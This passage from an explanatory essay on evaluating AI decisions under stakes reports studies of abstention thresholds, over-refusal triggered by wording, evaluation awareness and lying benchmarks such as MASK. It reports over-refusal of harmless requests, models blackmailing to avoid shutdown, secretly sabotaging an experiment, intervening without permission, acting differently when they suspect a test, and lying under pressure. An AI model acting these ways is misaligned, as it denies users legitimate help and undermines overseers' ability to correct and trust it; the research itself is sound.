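At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the prompt with the line might well have concluded that the models were abstaining because the threshold was 0.75, when they abstained about as often at 0.5.

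Other changes in wording mattered too. With a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35 percent of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10 percent under another. When the prompt gave no threshold and included a sentence letting the model say "I don't know", it abstained 55 percent of the time.

Abstention was already at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise. But it also stayed nearly flat in four larger or different models, where it was between 38 and 66 percent with the added line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased it by at most 3.4 points. This flat pattern could also be reasonable, because a model whose credence is below 0.5 in nearly all its answers should abstain at all three thresholds. One of the checkpoints, the released version of OLMo 3, abstained consistently on 483 of 500 questions, and when Moon made it answer them, it was right only 32 percent of the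 time. Low credence would be justified on average, but the model could still have answered more questions, since a model with better information about each one could pick out some worth answering.

That explanation doesn't work for the prompts without the line, where raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Moon also looked at individual questions across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. If a model declines a question at 0.5 but answers it at 0.9, no fixed credence fits both decisions, because under the rule the first implies a credence of at most 0.5 and the second a credence above 0.9. Decisions were inconsistent in this way on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and on 40 percent in the worst checkpoint.

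The theories of belief discussed earlier don't explain the pattern either. On Weatherson's theory, a model could believe its answer at low stakes and stop believing it at higher ones, but here the model declined at low stakes and answered at high ones. Mentioning a higher threshold may make a model more confident, a possibility Moon's design can't rule out, or the decisions may be unstable.

The size of the problem depends on what counts as abstaining. Moon used another language model to grade the replies, and it counted some as abstentions even though the abstention wasn't explicit in the first sentence. When Moon counted only replies with an explicit abstention in the first sentence, the share of inconsistent questions was between 32 and 54 percent for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3 percent for the rest. Moon's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, on models far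 smaller than the leading ones. Even so, the effect of the added line is so large that it would be unwise to compare abstention rates between prompts that describe the options differently.

### When the model knows the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it lacks an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by giving the model a question, its own earlier answer, and a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 80 percent, then asking it whether to give the answer or abstain.

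Under the rule, a model with 80 percent confidence should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. With 40 percent confidence it should abstain at both thresholds, and with 95 percent it should answer at both. Moon measured how much less likely a model became to answer as the threshold rose in cases where the rule called for a change, then subtracted the fall in cases where it didn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, which is low even for a model that responds gradually. Such a model could score about 0.22 if its thresholds were in the right places.

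The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the stated probability. The OLMo 3 checkpoints mostly relied on the stated probability, so their failure is harder to attribute to a lack of information. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only a quiz with a candidate answer, the average score rose to 0.182, so the models were a little better at applying a threshold when they had no specific answer to assess.

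Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with the supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold changed their abstention by only about 3 points. Being able to compare two numbers in a prompt doesn't seem to be enough to make a model compare its own confidence with the threshold.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a much easier threshold where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But that version answered 93 percent at 0.75 when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

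### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues found good evidence that confidence affects which questions a model declines. Moon's study and RiskEval don't rule this out, because a model may decline the questions it is least confident about regardless of where the researchers set the threshold.

Researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on, with an effect about ten times as strong as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easy the answer was to look up. A 0.1 increase in confidence made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77, although nobody had given it a threshold.

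In the steering experiment described earlier, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2 percent of questions without steering. At the strongest settings, suppressing the model's confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and boosting it lowered abstention to 7.0 percent.

The steering may have changed more than Gemma's confidence. The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26 percent to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability Gemma gives to the abstain option, and Gemma abstains exactly when that option is the most probable. Almost anything that made Gemma abstain less would therefore have appeared as a shift in confidence.

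Finally, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than *T* percent confident, with *T* ranging from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with the threshold in GPT-4o, as it should. They fitted an equation to its decisions and found the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. With *c* as its confidence in percent, and leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, this is

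*T* = 1.80 × *c* − 97.6

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, *T* would equal *c*. At 80 percent confidence, it should answer at any threshold below 80, but the equation gives a *T* of 46, so it would usually abstain at a threshold of 60. GPT-4o did respond to the threshold, but it abstained much more than the instruction required.

This is the opposite of what happened in RiskEval, where models answered far too often. The difference may be partly due to what abstaining meant. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that abstaining meant asking for advice from another model that knew all the correct answers, and the prompt set no penalty for asking. An agent that wanted the right answer would have good reason to ask, even when fairly confident. The assistant in the backup case is in a similar position when it asks a person to check, because the check may be a very small burden compared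 with losing the database.

The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions at thresholds below 80. The researchers therefore wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100. Gemma could then follow a threshold to some extent, but with a prompt chosen because it produced abstention. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4 percent of the time even without a stated threshold.

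### Contracts that cost money to fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs, instead of quiz questions with point penalties. A model could accept or decline each contract, earning an imaginary $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could do, so accepting all of them would bring no profit on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

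Every model expected to succeed more often than it did, even after failing several times. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates of success only slightly but became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models' decisions fitted their own estimates of success. For each model and each amount of money it had earned so far, they looked for the threshold of estimated success that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, which were too high.

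The thresholds also allowed them to work out how much each model cared about gains and losses. Let *u*(*w*) be the value of having *w* dollars. A model at its threshold *p* is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Suppose a model that has no money yet has a threshold of 0.7. If having nothing is worth 0 and having $1 is worth 1, then losing $1 must be worth −0.7/0.3, or about −2.33. A model that cared equally about winning and losing a dollar would have a threshold of 0.5. By this method, every model was risk-averse.

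The models may have been correcting for overconfidence rather than showing a dislike of losing money. A model that has failed several contracts it rated at 70 percent might learn that its "70 percent" means about an even chance, and require a higher figure before accepting, while still stating the same figures. Or the models may have been following their instructions, which told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

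The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, which makes them look more rational. The researchers also fitted the thresholds to the decisions afterwards, so even a model that accepted everything would fit a very low threshold perfectly. Still, the results are further evidence that models often act on something close to their stated confidence, at least when they have just stated it.

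The loss was $1 in every contract, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the stakes rise. A simple follow-up would offer the same contract with a loss of $10 or $100. In a separate experiment on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. An agent like this could apply the right threshold and still take a risk late in a task that it would have avoided at the start.

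### Why some models follow a threshold

In Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models switched from declining to acting at points close to the thresholds in their instructions. This seems to conflict with the results of RiskEval and Moon, but the experiments differed in several ways.

The studies differ partly in the models they tested. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models followed instructions more closely, and Moon tested small models. In three of Moon's model families, the larger model also responded more to the supplied probability. But model strength can't explain all the differences in their results. GPT-4o responded to a stated threshold, while newer models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely responded to the penalties in RiskEval.

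Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the threshold as a percentage and told it to judge its confidence before deciding. In RiskEval, a model had to turn a penalty into a threshold while trying to solve a difficult problem. Moon describes work by Cheng-Kuang Wu and others that suggests this difference matters. The leading models they tested declined more often as the penalty grew, but not as often as they should have. The models chose better when the researchers asked only for the decision, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Smolin and Wilder asked for a decision about a patient or a player in a game, and the model didn't have to produce an answer that might itself be wrong.

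The studies also used different thresholds. Smolin and Wilder's went no higher than 33.3 percent, RiskEval's went up to 99 percent, and Moon's were at least 50 percent except in the training experiments. At low thresholds, a model that is inclined to act will usually be right to do so. In RiskEval, policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and fell sharply at 10 and above, even though the models' behavior changed little. Low thresholds alone don't explain Smolin and Wilder's results, because the best models in that study declined to act when their inferred degree of belief was low enough.

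To test whether the assistant in the backup case responds to the stakes, an evaluator should raise the possible loss within the task and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Suppose she tests it with a loss of 10 and then a loss of 100, but mentions only in the second prompt that it may ask a person to check the backup. If it deletes the first time and asks for a check the second time, the added option may explain the change, rather than the higher loss. She should offer the same options in the same words each time and try several amounts on either side of 49. If the assistant asks for a check at every amount, including a loss of 1, its caution isn't a response to the stakes. It may doubt the backup, or it may have a reason for asking that is unrelated to its confidence.

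## When a model declines, how can an evaluator find out why?

A single refusal at high stakes doesn't show that the stakes were the reason. Suppose the assistant has read a clean server log, said that the backup is complete, and declined to delete the original. At least six explanations are possible, and each implies that a different change would alter the assistant's choice.

1. Its credence is low. It said that the backup was complete but is only, say, 60 percent confident. Better evidence should lead it to delete the original.
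2. Its credence is high, but the decision threshold is higher. It should still decline when the possible loss is large, but delete the original when the loss is small.
3. Training has given it a rule against this type of action. It should decline whatever the evidence and the stakes.
4. It lacks authorisation. It may be sure of the backup but assume that the engineer isn't entitled to approve the deletion. Approval from a manager should change its decision.
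5. It doubts that the situation is real. Its choice should depend on how realistic the scenario looks, even if the evidence and payoffs stay the same.
6. It fails to turn its belief into action. It should give the right answer when asked what someone ought to do, but not act on it, like the model that walked into walls it could correctly report.

The experiments described earlier give good reason to take seriously three explanations for a model declining, namely low credence, a high threshold and a failure to act on a belief. There is now also a fair amount of evidence for two others, trained rules and doubts about the scenario, though these can sound like excuses for an awkward result.

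### Refusals that follow the wording

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests partly by training them on examples of such requests paired with refusals. A model might learn from these examples to recognise harm, or only to associate certain words with refusing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models vary widely in this respect.

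Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated how the second kind of learning happens. They trained models on ordinary instructions together with 256 harmful requests and suitable replies. In one version, each reply to a harmful request began with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explained why. Another version left out the stock phrase and kept only the explanation. They tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

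Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39 percent of the harmless questions in one test set after training with the stock phrase, and 71 percent after training without it. On two sets of harmful requests, the model complied with 2 percent of each after training with the phrase, and with 2 percent of one and 6 percent of the other after training without it, so most of the extra refusals did not make it safer.

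Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a training set and removed only the harmful part. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 refused 4 percent of these harmless requests before safety training and 71 percent after it, although the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. When the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the originals much less, refusals fell to 45 percent. In another comparison, safety training led the model to refuse 96 percent of school maths problems. That rate fell to 1 percent when the researchers used harmless versions of the harmful requests as the training examples with helpful answers.

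Both studies used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so they show how a rule based on wording can arise, but not how common such rules are in commercial assistants. The problem also occurs in models that take images as well as text. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) describes a cue in such models that suppressed harmful requests written in plain words or set notation, but not those formatted as code.

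In the backup case, the word "delete" might be enough to cause a refusal. An evaluator could ask the assistant to delete a spare copy of a lunch menu, then ask it to free up the space that the original database occupies, without using that word. If it refuses the first request and carries out the second, it is responding to the wording. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly in this way and checking whether the behaviour changes as the proposed explanation predicts. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit that has worked before, not trying to convince anyone.

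A trained rule doesn't have to be so shallow. A developer might sensibly train an assistant never to take an irreversible step without a person's confirmation. That rule would apply to wiping the database, however the action was described, but not to wiping the lunch menu if somebody could easily restore it.

### Doubt about whether the situation is real

Models can often recognize artificial scenarios. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter various system prompts in real use. Most of the models judged scenarios from MASK, the benchmark for lying, much less plausible than prompts that real users had written. The question itself may have led them to judge the prompts artificial, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write such a prompt. For MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

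It is harder to show that doubts about whether a scenario is real change what a model does. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study in which models acted as autonomous agents in simulated companies, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reported that the models behaved differently depending on whether they stated that the scenario was real or a test. But this comparison groups the runs by what the model wrote, and a model already inclined to behave in a certain way might be more likely to call the scenario a test.

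*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) had models continue a piece of reasoning, either after a sentence about being in a test or with that sentence removed. Continuations that went on to discuss tests contained more refusals than the others, whether or not the original sentence was there. Talk of tests may therefore be a sign that the reasoning tends towards refusal, rather than a cause of the refusal.

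*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the Anthropic study with newer models and different scenarios. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, but its team decided to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 where it wrote that the scenario might be a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence either way. It also isn't a replication of the 2025 result, because the model and the scenario were both new.

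Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence about causes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model had been behaving well partly because it thought someone was testing it.

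But such an experiment can affect refusals directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed the neurons in QwQ-32B most closely associated with its remarks about being tested. The model then refused less often, but the loss of those remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the change. About half came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal.

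Doubt about whether a scenario is real may also affect models differently. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that shifting a model's awareness of tests changed its safety behaviour, and that the change depended on the model. A model that suspects a test might refuse in order to do well on it, or comply because nobody could get hurt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on models' answers. Doubt could therefore explain a given refusal, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it does, or that it always makes refusal more likely.

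An evaluator can't rule out that the assistant suspected a test just because it never mentions one. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked about testing after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

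Probes can't yet reliably show whether a model has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts in six open models, but the probes' scores were barely related to whether the models mentioned a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check probes and two other ways of reading the model's internal activity, none of which reliably detected when the model had recognised a test.

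The evaluator's best option is to vary how realistic the scenario is. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' suspicions depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the setting was realistic. Giving the engineer a sensible reason to delete the original may therefore help more than adding convincing details about the server. The evaluator can also start the test partway through a real session, using a record of it, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does.

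### Changing the evidence, the loss and the probability

To test the backup case, an evaluator could start with the refusal at a possible loss of 100, then change one thing at a time and run each version many times. Researchers have already tried three of these changes in some form, but with quiz questions, patients and games instead of irreversible actions.

The first method is to vary the evidence and keep the loss the same. The evaluator might add a report that someone has restored the backup on a spare machine and found every table. If the assistant declined because its credence was too low for the decision, it should now delete the original. If it was following a rule, it should still decline. Yamin and colleagues, and Smolin and Wilder, did something similar when they gave models many different patients with the same instructions.

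The next step is to vary the possible loss while keeping the log the same, as RiskEval varied the penalties for wrong answers. An assistant with a credence of 0.98 should start deleting when the possible loss falls below 49, and one with a credence of 0.6 should start only when it falls below 1.5.

That looks like a clear difference, but it depends on the assistant's valuing the loss as the prompt states it. Suppose its credence is 0.98 but it treats every unit of loss as if it were 30. It will then delete the original only when

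0.98 × 1 > 0.02 × 30 × *l*

which means when the stated loss *l* is below about 1.6. Its choices will look almost exactly like those of an assistant that is 60 percent confident and takes the payoffs as given.

An evaluator can distinguish these two explanations by telling the assistant that 98 percent of backups with logs like this one are complete. If the assistant was only 60 percent confident and accepts the new figure, the loss at which it stops deleting should rise from 1.5 to 49. If it was already 98 percent confident and exaggerates the loss, it should still stop at about 1.6.

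This works only if the assistant weighs the number against the possible loss, but the small models in Moon's study barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be right. The assistant must also believe the number. Smith and colleagues found that whether a model believes what it is told depends on the prompt. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was hard to get it to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, it almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing. An evaluator should therefore ask the assistant afterwards how likely the backup is to be complete, and check whether its answer is still near 98 percent.

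### Four proposed steps

The remaining steps are proposals. In the first, declining has a cost. Suppose the disk is full and the shop can't take orders until someone frees some space, so that declining loses *d* whether or not the backup is complete. Deleting is then better if

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l* > −*d*

which gives a threshold of

*p* > (*l* − *d*) / (*g* + *l*)

With a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 100, adding a penalty of 5 for declining lowers the threshold from 0.990 to 0.941. An assistant with a credence of 0.98 should now delete the original, while one with a credence of 0.6 should still decline. An assistant that follows a strict rule should also still decline, so this step helps an evaluator tell a rule from a high threshold.

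There is some reason to expect models to respond to this change. Moon describes a study by Zong and others in which models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for a mistake. But Moon suspects that whether abstaining earned anything mattered more than how much it earned. The evaluator should therefore try several costs, since comparing a cost of 5 with no cost might show only that the assistant responds to the presence of a cost.

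The second proposal is to offer a cheap check. Suppose the assistant can pay 0.5 to find out for certain whether the backup is complete. If it is, the assistant can delete the original and gain 1, and otherwise it can leave things as they are. With a credence of 0.98, the three options are worth

check first: 0.98 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.48

delete now: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × *l*

decline: 0

The assistant should delete at once if the possible loss is below 25 and check first if it is higher. This is a more demanding test than asking only whether it declines, because an assistant that always checks is not weighing the price of the check against the loss. What it does after a clean result is also informative. If it was unsure about the backup, or not sure enough, it should now delete the original. If it still refuses, its reason was something else. (In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o could ask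 for advice for free.)

The third proposal is to ask the assistant for advice. An engineer at another company describes the same log and the same payoffs, with a possible loss of 10, and asks whether to delete her original. An assistant with a credence of 0.98 should tell her to go ahead. If it gives this advice but won't delete the original itself in the same circumstances, it presumably doesn't doubt the backup. It may have a rule about its own actions, lack authorisation, or fail to use what it believes. The evaluator should make clear that the engineer will follow the advice, because otherwise a wrong answer has no consequences. Even then, an assistant that reacts to the word "delete" may also refuse to give advice.

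Finally, the evaluator can add a manager's approval. The message should say that the manager hasn't looked at the backup, since approval from someone who had checked it would also be evidence that it was complete. The evaluator shouldn't assume that authorisation will affect every model's decision. Lynch and colleagues studied models in a simulated AI company. In 13 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Grok 4.3 intervened without permission in only 3 of 20.

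### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for an assistant that takes the payoffs as stated. The assistant's credence is 0.6 in the low-credence column and 0.98 in the others.

| Change | Low credence | High threshold | Trained rule | No authorisation | Doubts the scenario | Belief not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful test restore, loss of 100 | Deletes | Deletes | Declines | Declines | Unclear | May still decline |
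| Same log, loss of 10 | Declines | Deletes | Declines | Declines | Unclear | May still decline |
| Told the probability is 0.98, loss of 10 | Deletes | Deletes | Declines | Declines | Unclear | May still decline |
| Declining costs 5, loss of 100 | Declines | Deletes | Declines | Declines | Unclear | May still decline |
| Check costs 0.5, loss of 100 | Checks, then deletes | Checks, then deletes | Declines even after a clean check | Asks for approval even after a clean check | Unclear | May ignore the result |
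| Advice to another engineer, loss of 10 | Advises against | Advises deleting | Advises deleting, if the rule covers only its own actions | Advises deleting | Unclear | Advises deleting |
| Manager's approval, loss of 10 | Declines | Deletes | Declines | Deletes | Unclear | May still decline |
| More realistic scenario, loss of 100 | Declines | Declines | Declines | Declines | May change its choice | May still decline |

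Some pairs of explanations remain hard to tell apart. A rule against deleting anything without a manager's approval predicts the same behaviour as a lack of authorisation, and there may be no real difference between the two. If a model ignores any probability the evaluator gives it, she also can't distinguish a low credence from an exaggerated view of the loss by watching whether it deletes or declines. She would need to test it on other decisions that depend on the backup but put no data at risk, such as whether to pay for a second backup tonight.

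Either a trained rule or a failure to use a belief could explain why a model gives good advice but refuses to act. Repeating the test helps a little, because a rule should produce the same refusal every time and a failure may not. But some failures are also consistent, like the preference for the letter A that Sobotka and colleagues found. The evaluator can swap the labels and order of the options, and let the model write out the expected payoffs before it chooses. If either change leads the model to delete the original, a rule against deletion was probably not the reason it refused.

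Doubt about the scenario is the hardest reason to isolate, because it could make a model either more or less likely to refuse. An assistant that silently suspects a test and refuses as a precaution behaves just like one that refuses because of a rule. A reaction to wording can also look like doubt. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an unreviewed post about six models, reports that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusal better than anything the models wrote about tests in their reasoning. The models may have recognised the tests without mentioning it, or the wording itself may have changed their behaviour.

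More than one explanation may be true at once. An assistant with a strict rule might also have a low credence. Its refusals would not reveal this, because they never vary, but its advice to the other engineer could.

### Are simulated stakes really stakes?

One objection to the whole protocol is that no real database disappears if the assistant makes a mistake, so its choices might show very little about what it would do if the loss were real.

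Payoffs stated in the instructions can test whether a model's behaviour responds to them, much as people who play poker for matchsticks still reveal what they think about the cards, provided they are trying to win. If the assistant deletes the original at a stated loss of 10 and declines at 100, with everything else the same, then the stated loss affects its choice, whether or not it cares about the outcome in any deeper sense. If its choice doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may just not be taking the stated loss seriously.

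The objection is also weaker for a language model than for a person, because even in real use the assistant has no money or data of its own to lose. In both real use and a test, it learns what is at stake for the customers by reading about it. It may believe the text in one case and not the other, but that is the same doubt about the scenario already discussed.

An evaluator could reduce that doubt by secretly backing up everything on a real server and then letting the assistant work there. Its instructions, tools and files could be the same as in ordinary use, and nothing would be lost if the assistant deleted the original too soon. If it declined at the same stated losses on the real server as in the simulation, she would have much better reason to trust the simulated results for that kind of decision.

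## Can evaluations of lying and deception rely on these criteria?

Suppose the assistant tells the engineer that the backup is complete when it isn't. If the assistant believed what it said, it made a mistake, but if it believed that the backup had failed, it lied, which is much more serious. Its words are the same either way, so an evaluator needs evidence beyond the statement to find out what it believed.

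Developers already publish lying rates for their models, and at least one has set a limit on them. A critical web post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a limit of 50 percent on the dishonesty score from MASK, the lying benchmark mentioned earlier. A week later, xAI announced a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

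### How MASK measures lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Earlier honesty tests often measured whether a model's answers were correct, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more.

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private so that testers can check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

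1. The tester gives the model a scenario in which a false statement would serve some other goal, such as protecting an employer, and records its reply.
2. In separate conversations without this pressure, she asks the model about the proposition three times. For a yes-or-no proposition, she also asks two related questions.
3. Another language model reads the replies and decides which answer, if any, each one commits to.
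4. A program compares the answers. If the unpressured answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicts them counts as a lie. If they disagree, the model has no belief about the matter and can't have lied. A vague reply under pressure counts as an evasion.

Ren and colleagues left out scenarios that mention new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its mind. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time.

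They tested 30 models. The table gives their results for five of them. The honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
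| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best honesty score in the table, mostly because it rarely gave a clear answer under pressure or had a consistent belief to contradict. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested counting only honest answers and lies. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 64 percent and Llama 3.2 1B 51 percent. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores. The link between computing power and lower honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief.

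These models are now old. In October 2026, honesty scores on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the private examples, ranged from about 42 to 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3 percent and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6 percent. The top score was already 96.1 percent in a September 2025 version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, so the benchmark can show little further improvement among the best models.

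### Does the belief survive the pressure?

A statement made under pressure is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes when it makes the statement. MASK's neutral questions show what the model says in another conversation, where nothing depends on the answer. Treating that answer as the model's belief under pressure assumes that the pressure doesn't change the belief.

Ren and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of belief. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, as long as it answers related questions consistently. This is the assertion test with added consistency checks. If we treat it as a definition, pressure can never change a belief, because the unpressured answer stays the same. That fits theories like Ross and Schroeder's, on which beliefs persist at high stakes, better than Weatherson's, on which they can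 lapse.

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.98 that the backup is complete, and says so when someone asks in passing. The engineer then says that she will delete the customer records if the assistant confirms this. Deleting them could bring a gain of 1 or a loss of 100. The table shows how to classify three possible replies.

| Reply at high stakes | MASK's method | If the belief persists | If the belief has lapsed |
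|---|---|---|---|
| "It's complete." | Honest | Sincere | Claims more than it believes |
| "I can't be sure." | Evasive | True, but holds back a belief | Sincere |
| "It's incomplete." | Lie | Lie | Contradicts no belief it now has |

The last reply is the most troubling. On Weatherson's theory, the high stakes leave the assistant with no belief either way, so it hasn't lied by Ren and colleagues' definition. But it has told the engineer something it considers only 2 percent likely, and it would be odd to call that honest, whatever one thinks about outright belief.

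The evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the assistant's statement with its credence. Higher stakes need not change the credence, and an assistant that flatly asserts something to which it gives a credence of 0.02 is dishonest on either theory. The available measures of credence are rough. They are good enough to catch a flat denial of something the assistant thinks almost certain, but much less useful for judging a reply like "I can't be sure".

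Weatherson's theory is also less of a problem for MASK than for the backup case. A press officer who wants to hide the poverty rate would rather deny that it was above 5 percent whether or not she assumes that it was, so on Weatherson's theory she can still believe that it was while she denies it. Similarly, the pressure in MASK mostly gives the model a reason to say something false, without making it dangerous to rely on what is true.

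Some evidence also suggests that the models kept their beliefs under pressure. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK. If pressure had changed what the models believed, their statements would have been sincere, and valuing honesty would probably have made no difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same training could have produced both the preference for honesty and less lying.

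### Asking again under pressure

A model with a reason to lie once usually has the same reason to lie again. Smith and colleagues point out that this makes questioning unreliable when a model is keeping up a lie. If an evaluator asks the assistant what it believes while it is still under pressure, and it repeats that the backup is incomplete, the evaluator learns little, because a sincere speaker would repeat it too.

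She could instead remove the pressure and then ask the model whether it lied. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasions, GPT-4o's account of whether it had lied matched MASK's label in 83.6 percent of cases. This supports the labels, but a belief that lapsed under pressure could return once the pressure is gone, so a later admission may not show what the model believed earlier.

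A better approach is to give the model a decision in the same conversation that it has no reason to change to support its lie. Suppose the assistant has just told the engineer that the backup is incomplete, and must now decide whether to reserve an hour of server time tonight to run it again. It has no reason to think that she will see its choice. If it doesn't reserve the time, although doing so has little downside and it normally reruns failed backups, it probably doesn't believe what it told her. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a speaker's assertions as the most convincing evidence of an intent to deceive. They note that models that only converse provide little such evidence, and suggest studying agents that use tools.

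The evaluator also has to consider which bearer she is testing. MASK asks its neutral questions of a model told only that it is a helpful assistant, while the pressured model may have a different role. For the poverty rate this may not matter much, because both instances draw on the same weights. It matters more when the model has to form an opinion during the conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model could reach quite different opinions about the same case after different reasoning, so the pressured instance might contradict the neutral one because it honestly disagrees. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can copy the conversation just before the pressure begins and ask her neutral question in the copy.

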